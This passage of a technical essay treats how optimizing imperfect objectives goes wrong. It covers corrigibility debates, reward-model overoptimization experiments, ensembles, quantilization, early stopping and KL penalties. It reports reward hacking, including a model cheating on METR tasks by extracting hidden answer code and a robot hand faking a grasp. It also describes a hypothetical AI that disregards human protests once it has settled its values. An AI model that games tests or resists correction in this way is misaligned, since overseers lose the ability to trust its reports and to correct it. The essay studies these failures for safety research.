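Yudkowsky answers proposals of this kind by arguing that the agent still has a formal objective, which is whatever its inference procedure would conclude from all the available evidence. This conclusion replaces the designer's written reward as T, and the written reward becomes part of the evidence. If the agent's prior or its model of the designer is wrong, the new T may differ from V, and learning still brings the agent closer to T.

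He gives the example of an AI system whose objective defines human values in terms of human brains. At first the system has little information about brains, so it treats people's protests as evidence and heeds them. Later it studies a brain in enough detail to determine that its definition implies giving people heroin. Protests then no longer affect its estimate, because it has already worked out everything its definition requires. Its uncertainty had protected people, just as noise protected the restriction in the earlier example.

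Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this as a dispute between Yudkowsky's organization, MIRI, and CHAI, the research centre that Stuart Russell leads at Berkeley. It gives the example of an AI system that is meant to optimize human preferences and decides to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The system is uncertain about the colour and can learn more about it, but it isn't uncertain about whether people want paperclips.

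Yudkowsky expects that making the uncertainty permanent would not help much either. If no evidence can change the agent's beliefs about T, a person who shouts "stop" can't change them. If the agent is so cautious that it never underestimates the possible gap between T and V, it may never act. Its operators would then be tempted to switch off the caution in cases that looked safe, and the agent's search could find cases that looked safe but weren't.

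Corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes a system that allows for the possibility that its whole formula for learning what people want is wrong, in a way that "isn't just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over". Such a system would let its programmers intervene even after it had drawn every conclusion that the formula supports. There is no agreed way to express this mathematically, so the proposal describes what a solution should do without providing one.

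Yudkowsky's answer depends on the procedure being wrong. If the prior includes V and the model of human behaviour is accurate enough, the agent's estimates can converge on V, and the specification error disappears. Defenders of Russell's approach therefore say that the problem is a bad prior, and that an agent that has correctly learned what people want has no reason to defer to them when they make a mistake. Critics accept much of this but reply that specifying a suitable prior may be as hard as the original problem. Yudkowsky thinks a procedure for learning human values could be much simpler to specify than the values themselves, so inverse reward design may make the designer's task easier without removing it.

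The argument also concerns an agent that has learned all it can. An agent that is still uncertain about the right things can ask the designer questions, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such questions to be essential. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective while the agent acts, using the designer's feedback and what the agent learns about her wishes. Their theorems cover only objectives fixed in advance and leave open when continued updating would be enough.

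### How far the claim holds

Shrinkage doesn't repair specification error when an agent only shrinks its estimates of T according to how noisy they are. If "shrinkage" includes any Bayesian estimate of V, however, it can lower the score of a mis-scored option or even reverse a ranking, given relevant data or a prior and a model of the designer that are close enough to the truth. Such an estimate needs information about V, or about the mistakes people make when writing objectives, which the agent can't get by estimating T more precisely.

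An unrepaired error may also do little harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that even a hackable objective may lead to a policy that performs well. If the mis-scored option had a T of 2 instead of 6, the agent would choose it only about 9% of the time when the noise variance is 1, and about 10% of the time when it knows T exactly. The option's true value would still be −4, and shrinkage would not have corrected its score.

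## How to tell which error is present

Learning more about T helps a designer if her agent's estimates are noisy but can hurt her if T is wrong, so she needs to know which error she has before she chooses a remedy. She can run four tests, and the table shows the average result to expect under each error when it is the only one present.

| Test | Estimation noise | Proxy noise | Specification error |
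|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the winner's T again on fresh data | The estimate falls | No change | No change |
| Measure the winner's V by an independent method | V matches the new estimate of T | V is below T | V is usually below T |
| Select harder | V lags behind the score and usually keeps rising | The same | V may rise, level off or fall, even below the average option |
| Look for features that the winners share | Only those of good options | The same | Also a feature that T overrates |

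Applicant A in the hiring example had an estimated mark of 90. Averaging many readings of A's paper would lower the estimate to 84, and averaging many exams would lower it to 79. Only A's performance in the job would reveal the remaining nine points of error, which came from coaching.

A single fresh estimate of the winner is weak evidence of which error is present. In the 100-option example, with estimation noise alone, the fresh estimate is lower than the first by 1.77 on average, but higher about one time in twelve. The fresh data must also not have been used to choose the winner, or they will contain some of the same lucky errors.

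The second test needs a method that doesn't share the measure's faults. Another written exam would reward coaching as much as the first did. The designer should also measure some options that T ranks low. In the recommender example, T and V were equal at the state the system chose, and the error appeared only in the better states that the system had passed over.

In the third test, she compares the winners' true value at several levels of selection. Independent noise with light tails makes V lag behind the score but doesn't make it fall, while heavy-tailed independent noise can bring V back down to the average of unselected options. Independent noise alone could therefore explain a fall from a peak, but not a fall below that average. Gui and colleagues found such a fall in code writing, where the top-scoring programs were correct less often than a randomly chosen one. A rising curve doesn't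 show that the measure is sound, because harder selection may still reach an option that T badly overrates.

The fourth test can work with little selection. Suppose 300 people apply for the job, 100 of them have taken the coaching course, and coached and uncoached applicants are equally good at the work. If marks would have a standard deviation of 10 without the course, and the course adds nine points, about eight of the ten highest marks will belong to coached applicants.

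That pattern alone doesn't prove a fault, because coached applicants might also be more conscientious. The owner should compare people who do the job equally well and check whether the coached ones had higher marks. If she looks through a hundred features, a few will probably stand out by chance, so she should check those features on a new batch of applicants.

For language models, Wang and colleagues list some features that are likely to raise an answer's score without improving the answer, including length, flattery, polite phrasing and elaborate formatting. A developer can test the effect of length directly by padding an answer without adding content and checking whether its score goes up.

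### The gold reward model experiment

The third test takes a lot of work when V is a human judgement, because people have to judge the winners at every level of selection. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this work by replacing people with a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose score they treated as the true value. For each pair of answers from a language model, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred.

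They used 90,000 of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and varied the number of labels in other runs. The gold score is V here and the proxy score is T. They then optimized against the proxies by best-of-n selection and by reinforcement learning, which gradually changes the language model itself.

They measured selection pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the answers before and after optimization. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

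KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d for the square root of this divergence, and the gold score set to zero at the start, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold score, α governs the early gains and β governs how quickly they wear off. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, and it predicted the new results well. (They warn that the other formula probably fails near zero, where its slope is infinite.)

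Larger proxies had a smaller β, and proxies trained on more data reached higher gold scores with a smaller gap between proxy and gold scores. Language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap, which suggests that the turning point depended mainly on the reward model. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a developer can't use KL divergence to compare selection pressure between the two methods.

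### What a fall in the gold score implies

Gao and colleagues compared these curves with what they would expect under regressional Goodhart. When V and the noise are normal and independent, the expected gold score for a given proxy score follows the shrinkage formula, adjusted for the noise's mean if it isn't zero. They also proved an approximate version for noise confined to a very narrow range. Because the shrinkage factor is positive, the expected gold score must rise whenever the proxy score does, but the gold scores in the experiment rose and then fell. They concluded that either the noise broke the assumptions or another kind of error was present.

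Heavy-tailed independent noise would break the assumptions, and it could make the gold score rise and then fall back to its starting level. The fitted best-of-n curve continues below that level, but this is an extrapolation, and checking it could take an enormous search. Suppose the gold score peaks at n = 150, where the divergence is about 4. The curve returns to its starting level at twice the peak's distance, where distance is the square root of the divergence. The divergence there is about 16, which requires an n of roughly 25 million.

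Other evidence makes heavy-tailed noise an unlikely explanation. The labels contained no random mistakes, because the answer with the higher gold score always won. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues later measured also seemed to have light tails. Gao and colleagues expect that extremal Goodhart mainly caused the fall, because selection moved the answers away from those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy could keep rewarding length after extra length had stopped helping.

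Gao and colleagues also suggest that the early shortfall, where gold rises more slowly than proxy, measures the regressional part. This is less convincing. A proxy that rewards length because informative answers tend to be long would produce the same shortfall, and they say that such a causal error would look much like a regressional one in their experiment. If gold later falls, the shape of the curve can rule out simple noise as the explanation for the fall, but it can't establish that noise caused the earlier shortfall.

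The gold score is only a stand-in for human judgement. One of their sample questions is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer with the highest proxy score among 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The top answer among 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. The top answer among 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's, though most people would prefer the sponge. The third test needs an average over many questions because the gold score for a single question can rise, fall and then rise again as the number of answers grows, as it does here.

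### A larger version of the experiment

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and searched up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score it reached at any level of selection.

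This peak grew roughly in line with √log M, which rises by only about 40% while M rises 500-fold. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well (an R² of 0.990, against 0.992 for √log M), so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for this exact formula.

Their theoretical model explains why more data would help so slowly. It treats the true values of answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and p is the chance that any given answer suits the prompt. The average gain over an unselected answer is then at most

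σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted divergence. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about the rest. However hard the agent searches, it can do no better on average than the best suitable answer among those 2M, and the best of many normal draws increases only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

An agent that used the data perfectly would reach this ceiling and stay there. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the benefit of selection but doesn't explain why the gold score falls. The score can fall only if the proxy misuses the data or contains some error that the model leaves out. Aouad and colleagues also cite earlier work that found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

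### When a random error becomes permanent

Most of the error in these proxies is hard to classify because it came from the particular training data, the limits of the model and the way training went. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on 10,000 comparisons and it overrates answers that open with a quotation, because a few very good answers in her sample happened to do so. Another sample would have produced a different quirk. Over all the samples she might have drawn, the error could average zero, as noise does, but the model she actually trained will overrate every such answer.

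She can write the error in the score of an answer x as

r(x) − V(x) = [r(x) − r̄(x)] + [r̄(x) − V(x)]

where r is the model she has and r̄ is the average score over all the models she could have trained in the same way. Statisticians call the second bracket bias, and the size of the first, averaged over training samples, determines the variance. More comparisons usually shrink the first. The second remains even if she retrains many times.

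How the developer should classify the first bracket depends on what she can still resample. While she can collect new comparisons and retrain the model, it is noise in her attempt to learn what people prefer. Once she freezes the model and uses its score as the objective, the whole error belongs to T, and scoring the same answer again repeats the error. It is then specification error if a feature she could describe, such as an opening quotation, predicts it. If the errors of different answers have nothing in common, it acts as proxy noise, even though each error is permanent.

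The method of optimization matters too. Best-of-n can pick an answer because of an error peculiar to that answer. Reinforcement learning has to answer new prompts, so it can repeatedly exploit only the errors that many answers share. Specification error is therefore the safer assumption when reinforcement learning uses a fixed reward model. Maier and colleagues draw a related distinction between limited data, which alter the learning objective, and limited model capacity and imperfect optimization, which do not.

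To separate sampling error from error shared by all models trained the same way, a developer can train a second model on new comparisons and use it to score the first model's winner. Suppose the first model scores 100 answers with the same variances as in the 100-option example, so that its winner scores 3.55 on average but is worth 1.77. If the errors come entirely from the sample, the second model will score the winner at 1.77 on average. If half of the error variance is common to all models trained this way, the second model will score it at 2.66 on average, and half of the overrating will go undetected.

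Agreement between reward models, including those in an ensemble, is weak evidence that any of them is right. Gao and colleagues mention strong correlation between reward models as one reason their synthetic results might not carry over to real settings. A second reward model used to check the first also needs new data. When they trained a reward model four times on the same 2,000 comparisons, the gold score didn't improve, but training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

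### Inconsistent annotators and shared bias

An annotator may prefer one of two answers on Monday and the other on Tuesday. The effect of this noise shrinks as the developer collects more labels, but the effect of a preference that most annotators share, such as one for confident answers, does not.

Suppose two answers are equally good, but every annotator has a 60% chance of choosing the longer one. With ten labels, the longer answer could easily lose. With a thousand, it will almost certainly win by about 600 to 400. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual formula for turning such choices into scores, the difference between the two rewards is the logarithm of the odds:

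log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

More labels bring the learned difference closer to 0.41, but the correct value is zero. If the developer asks the same people again, she will learn how inconsistent they are, but not that they are biased. To detect the bias, she needs a different kind of judgement, such as one from experts who have time to check the facts.

An annotator's stable personal taste can act as either random noise or specification error, depending on how many people label the data. If hundreds of people with unrelated tastes each label a few answers, their tastes mostly cancel out, but if one person labels everything, the reward model learns that person's taste and the policy can exploit it.

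Aouad and colleagues tested inconsistency by drawing labels at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The peak gold score still grew at about the same slow rate, though the fit was a little looser. Neither this experiment nor the one by Gao and colleagues tests shared bias, because both define the gold score as correct. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't, which could happen even if the people judging it agreed with each other perfectly.

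### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

Random and systematic uncertainty can also appear together in a single published measurement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

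| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The intervals reflect the limited number of tasks and attempts. METR could narrow them with more of both, but that wouldn't settle which row to use, because the rows measure different things. The last row counts any passing result, while the first counts only work within the rules. The first may understate ability, since a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to finish the task honestly. The middle interval is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks.

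The right row depends on V. An employer who wants reliable software should not count a stolen answer as a success. Someone worried about what the model could achieve by any means might count some of the exploits. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This is a version of the second test, but a weak one if the model could also have cheated on those other benchmarks.

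METR extended its measurements in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. This is a reason not to read the earlier software scores as a measure of research ability in general, though it doesn't show that those scores were wrong.

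The human times behind the horizons also contain errors. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons with random uncertainty in how long people take on each task, which widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would instead multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

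The estimated doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change their growth rate. But if the people who attempted harder tasks were also more skilled, the error would depend on task length and could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

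## Which corrections reduce which error

Reading the paper more slowly, setting more exams and offering a trial period in the job would each have lowered the owner's figure for applicant A from 90 towards 70, but each reduces a different error. The table shows how the common corrections affect each error. "Removes" means that the average disappointment due to that error falls to zero.

| Correction | Estimation noise | Proxy noise | Specification error |
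|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the estimates of T | Removes | No effect | No effect |
| Collect more data about T | Reduces | No effect | No effect |
| Value the winner with a second, independent estimate of T | Removes | No effect | No effect |
| Average several measures with independent noise | No effect | Reduces | No effect |
| Combine an ensemble of reward models | No effect | Reduces | Reduces |
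| Quantilize | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| Stop optimizing early | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| Penalize departures from a base policy | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| Collect new data about V and revise T | No effect | Reduces | Reduces |

Quantilization, early stopping and penalties restrict the search without changing any scores, so in those rows "reduces" means the error usually does less harm.

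### Better estimates of the objective

Shrinkage removes the agent's average disappointment if its prior is right. A second estimate of the chosen option removes it without a prior, if its data wasn't used to make the choice. Neither correction makes the estimates themselves more accurate, and doing that takes more data. In the 100-option example, averaging four estimates of each option cuts the average disappointment from 1.77 to 0.56, and averaging sixteen cuts it to 0.15.

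All of these data concern T, so they leave specification error untouched and can even make its consequences worse.

### Double Q-learning

Q-learning, a common method of reinforcement learning, involves a long chain of choices between noisy estimates. The agent keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for every situation s and action a. The estimate is the total reward the agent expects if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can, with each later step's reward counting for less by a discount factor γ. When the agent takes action a, receives a reward r and arrives in situation s′, it moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards

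r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

The highest estimate is too high on average because of the optimizer's curse. The agent copies the excess into its estimate for the earlier situation, and then into its estimates for the situations before that.

Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, gives the agent two tables, A and B, and changes the update:

1. The agent uses both tables to choose an action, for example by averaging them, and observes the reward and the new situation s′.
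2. It picks one table at random to update. Suppose it picks A.
3. It finds the action a* that table A rates highest in s′.
4. It looks up a* in table B and moves its estimate in table A towards r + γQ_B(s′, a*).

Table B is updated from different experiences, so the luck that put a* at the top of table A doesn't affect B's estimate of a*. When the algorithm picks B, the tables swap roles.

Van Hasselt proves that, for a single choice between options with independent samples, the second estimate is right on average for the option chosen. If the agent might choose a worse option, this estimate is on average lower than the best option's value, by the average amount the agent loses by choosing wrongly. Double Q-learning can therefore underestimate the best option's value.

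He tested both methods on roulette. The agent can place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away, which earns nothing. After updating every action in each of 100,000 rounds, Q-learning valued every bet at $22.63 to $22.67. A learning rate that declined more slowly brought this down to about $9.60. Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster and showed no significant underestimation.

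The errors lasted so long because the agent valued each bet partly by the highest estimate among all the bets, so an overestimate common to all of them fed back into each new estimate. With van Hasselt's discount factor of 0.95 and a learning rate of 1/n in round n, such an overestimate shrinks by only about 30% between round 100 and round 100,000.

Less biased estimates can also lead to better choices. In a small maze with random rewards, van Hasselt's double method earned much more per step than Q-learning, although after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting square was hardly more accurate. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still calls overestimation pervasive in many reinforcement learning algorithms.

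Van Hasselt proves that Double Q-learning's estimates converge to the exact values for whatever reward the agent receives, given unlimited experience and some technical conditions. Suppose a programmer forgets to subtract the one-dollar stake from the roulette reward. Each bet then appears to earn 94.7 cents on average, and betting for ever appears to be worth 0.947/(1 − 0.95), or about $18.95. Double Q-learning would converge to that figure, and the agent would never stop betting. The figure is correct for the reward as written, but the true value of betting for ever is −$1.05.

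### Averaging several measures

A designer who worries about luck in her measure can use several measures and average them. Suppose that each has a noise variance of σ² and that the noise in any two of them has a correlation of ρ. The noise variance of the average of k measures is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

The variance falls to σ²/k when the noise is independent (ρ = 0), but never below ρσ² when the noise is correlated. The table applies this to the 100-option example, where each measure has a noise variance of 1 and the agent knows every score exactly.

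| Measures averaged | Noise variance if independent | Winner's average V | Noise variance if ρ = 0.5 | Winner's average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.77 | 1 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2.24 | 0.63 | 1.97 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 2.43 | 0.53 | 2.03 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.51 | 0.5 | 2.05 |

Four independent measures of V reduce the designer's error more than any number of measures that share half their noise. She can't tell from how closely the measures agree whether their noise is independent or shared, unless she also knows how much V varies.

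Coaching causes a shared error because it raises scores on every version of the exam. But if the owner averaged the mean of fifty exams with two assessments that coaching doesn't affect, such as a work sample and a report from a former employer, the nine points it adds would fall to three. With luck averaged out of all three assessments, A would score 73, C 77 and B 78, so she would hire the right person. The table at the start of the section gives "no effect" for specification error because it assumes that the measures share the same fault, but when their faults differ, averaging reduces the effect of each one.

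### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models trained for the same task. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles in Gao and colleagues' setting, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. They trained five proxy reward models on the same labels for 46,000 prompts, varying only the random seed, which determined the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels, roughly as often as human annotators disagree.

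They combined the five scores in three ways:

- the mean
- the lowest of the five
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance between the five

Suppose four models score an answer 2 and a fifth scores it 7. The mean is 3, the lowest score is 2, and the mean minus half the variance is 1. Another answer gets 2.8 from all five models. It ranks lower on the mean but higher on the other two measures, which are more cautious because they give less credit for one model's high score.

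In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The gold score did not decline under either cautious rule, but it did decline under averaging the models' scores when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline, but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for departing from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably reduced its performance. Most of the benefit came from the first four or five models in the ensemble.

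All five models saw the same labels, including the same wrong ones, so combining them could cancel only errors that depended on the seeds. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied how much variety an ensemble needs. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and trained five reward models from each, giving 25 reward models per task and size. They then compared ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared one.

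All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But two reward models from different pretraining runs chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time when summarizing Reddit posts or acting as a helpful assistant. Eisenstein and colleagues also measured how often the selected summary beat one from the unoptimized language model, according to a larger reward model:

| Scoring of summaries (largest models) | Win rate |
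|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five with shared pretraining, mean score | 87.3% |
| Five with separate pretraining, mean score | 90.0% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. Evaluations by a separate language model not trained on those data also favored the ensembles, but they showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's evaluations did.

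The ensemble couldn't penalize faults that all its members shared. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers used a list format. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers did. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the original, while models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to be uncertain about close calls but too confident about inputs far from their training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

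The table's ensemble row is marked "reduces" for specification error because an ensemble can reduce only the faults that its members don't all share. A reward model's bias toward lists, for example, is a systematic fault in the objective, whatever its origin. An ensemble will reduce this bias if it arose by chance in one training run, since other runs will mostly lack it, but an ensemble of any size will keep it if every run produces it.

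Later researchers have mainly tried to reduce the computation that ensembles require. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one model with three scoring heads and reports that this prevented much of the decline in gold score seen with a single reward model. The heads share almost all their parameters, so they probably share more errors than separate models do. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews methods that average the models' parameters instead of their scores, and others that send different prompts to different specialist components. It also notes that a single improved model can still inherit systematic biases, which an ensemble can correct only if some of its members lack them.

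### Quantilization

The remaining corrections don't require knowing what is wrong with the objective. Jessica Taylor proposed an agent called a quantilizer in a paper MIRI announced in 2015. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over options, such as the actions a person might take in the same position. It ranks these options by T and picks one at random from the top fraction q, with probability proportional to its base probability.

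An option in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other option becomes impossible. So no option is ever more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. Suppose that T leaves out a cost c(a), which is never negative, so that V = T − c. Then

average cost under the quantilizer ≤ (average cost under the base distribution)/q

If people acting normally cause some disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1% causes it at most once in a thousand, even if T gives the disaster the highest score. This guarantee is weak for a system that makes thousands of decisions a day, because the system could still cause the disaster daily.

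The next table uses the same 10,000 computer programs, including the one that had a true value of −4 but overwrote its test result with a 6. The base distribution picks a program at random.

| Fraction q | Programs the agent picks from | Chance of picking the faulty one | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.75 |
| 1% | 100 | 1% | 2.60 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10% | 2.64 |
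| 0.01% | 1 | almost 100% | −4 |

The best program is worth 3.85 on average, so even a well-chosen q loses about 1.2. The designer would lose about as much if every test result were correct. She also has to choose q without knowing how many programs are faulty. With ten faulty programs instead of one, q = 0.1% would be nearly as bad as maximizing, while q = 1% would still yield about 2.

Best-of-n selection has a similar guarantee, because drawing n options can't make any option more than n times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw. Picking the best of 100 random programs also limits the chance of choosing the faulty one to 1%, but the average V of the chosen program is 2.4 instead of 2.6.

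*When to use quantilization* gives two assumptions behind the original guarantee. The first is that the part of the designer's wishes that T leaves out can only count against an option. The second is that the people whose behaviour supplies the base distribution do reasonably well by the omitted standard. The argument for the second is that someone writing a reward function may forget some possible failures but is unlikely to leave out the mistakes she often makes herself. If the base behaviour often causes the omitted harm, the bound, which is the average harm under that behaviour divided by q, is too weak to be useful.

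### Stopping early

A designer can also let the agent optimize T in steps and stop it before the true value starts to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically why the true value falls and derives a rule for when to stop.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a region with flat sides. Expected reward is linear in the frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the region. An agent that increases the proxy reward as fast as possible moves in the proxy's direction, and the true reward also rises if its direction is less than 90 degrees away. When the agent reaches a side of the region, it has to move along that side. This new direction may be more than 90 degrees from that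 of the true reward, in which case the true reward falls.

Suppose a designer values both the speed and the maintainability of a program but rewards only speed. Plot speed upwards and maintainability to the right, with the current program at zero on both. T points straight up, and V, the sum of the two, points up and to the right at 45 degrees from T. The first unit of speed doesn't reduce maintainability, so the agent moves straight up and V rises from 0 to 1. Each further unit reduces maintainability by two units, so the agent then moves up and to the left along the limit. When it has gained three units of speed, V has fallen to −1.

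The stopping rule requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The agent stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below

sin θ × (the gain per unit of distance in the proxy's own direction)

In the example, the gain per unit of distance is 1 at first and about 0.45 along the limit. With θ = 45 degrees, the threshold is 0.71, so the agent stops at the corner, where V is 1. If the designer had wrongly assumed the angle was at most 20 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.34, and the agent would have continued until V was −1.

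Karwowski and colleagues tested this in mazes, cliff walks and randomly generated environments with random pairs of true and proxy rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. With a correct θ, the stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment. It loses reward because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ would begin to fall, even though most of the others would still be rising. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

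T alone isn't enough to estimate the bound θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of training data or a sample of expert judgements, both of which carry information about V.

### Penalties for leaving the base policy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the penalty is usually a weight β times the KL divergence between the trained language model and its base model. Kwa and colleagues proved four theorems about what such a penalty can achieve, which again depends on how often extreme errors occur.

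Theorem 1 shows that for any heavy-tailed reward distribution with a finite average, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high average and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. Suppose that under the base policy, the chance of a reward above t is 1/t² for every t from 1 upwards, so the average is 2. If a new policy draws one answer in 2,000 from those with rewards above 10,000 and otherwise behaves like the base policy, its average reward is 12, but its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.005. If it instead draws one answer in 200,000 from those with rewards above a million, the average is still 12 and the divergence falls to about 0.00007. A KL penalty hardly discourages either policy. If the huge rewards come from errors, V stays about the same because so few answers have changed.

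Theorem 2 shows that when rewards are light-tailed, a small divergence permits only a small increase in the average reward. For a normal distribution, a divergence of 0.005 allows an increase of at most a tenth of a standard deviation. Theorem 3 extends the heavy-tailed result to systems that write one token at a time and receive a reward for the finished text, as language models do. So when V is light-tailed but errors make T heavy-tailed, some policies close to the base model have an enormous T but no more true value than the base model. Training won't necessarily find these policies. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the divergence would grow.

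Theorem 4 gives the favourable case. If V and the error are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the average V of the best policy under the penalty grows without limit as β approaches zero. The best policy multiplies the base probability of every answer by a factor proportional to

exp(T/β) = exp(V/β) × exp(N/β)

where N is the error. When V and N are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V, and the first favours better answers. If V follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, its new average is 1/β.

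Kwa and colleagues say that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice, and that obvious ways of weakening it don't work. In one example, V is normal with variance 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The measure is unbiased at every level of V, but the highest scores nearly all belong to mediocre options with large errors. Kwa and colleagues say that the average V of the options scoring above a threshold approaches 0 as the threshold rises. The limit should be 1, because options with V near 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score, but in either case the average V stops growing.

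Scores sampled from real reward models mostly looked light-tailed. To reach more extreme scores, a search algorithm looked for token strings that one model would rate unusually highly. The strings it found scored only moderately well and were extraordinarily improbable. A language model that wrote the best one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward for a KL divergence of about 13, and ordinary selection could gain far more for the same divergence. The search couldn't cover every possible string, so heavier tails may still exist.

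Kwa and colleagues think the gold scores in the experiment by Gao and colleagues fell because the errors depended on the true value, so the policy reached high proxy scores through features that made its answers worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

A developer could also limit the reward itself to a fixed range, which rules out heavy tails. This suits some tasks but distorts others. For example, a trading agent with a capped reward would get the same reward whether it lost slightly more than the cap or a thousand times more.

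A penalty's effect also depends on what it measures. According to Kwa and colleagues, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues showed that a KL penalty on actions can be ineffective, and proposed limiting changes in which situations the agent visits. Suppose a car makes 1,000 steering decisions on a trip, and its base policy has a one-in-a-million probability of leaving the road at each. A policy that leaves the road at the first decision and then behaves like the base policy has a KL divergence from it of 13.8 over the trip, or 0.014 per decision. But the share of time off the road rises from about 0.05% to nearly 100%, and the KL divergence between the two distributions of situations is about 7.6. Kwa and colleagues point out that their heavy-tailed results also apply to a penalty on changes in the situations visited if it uses KL divergence.

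Laidlaw's definition of reward hacking, in *Correlated Proxies*, assumes a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the base policy. Combined with a limit on how far the agent departs from that policy, such a correlation does guarantee something. Scale T and V so that both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and let r be their correlation. Then T equals rV plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with V, and for any new policy

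average V ≥ [average T − √((1 − r²)χ²)]/r

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared ratio of new to old probabilities under the base policy and subtracts 1. For a quantilizer, it equals 1/q − 1.

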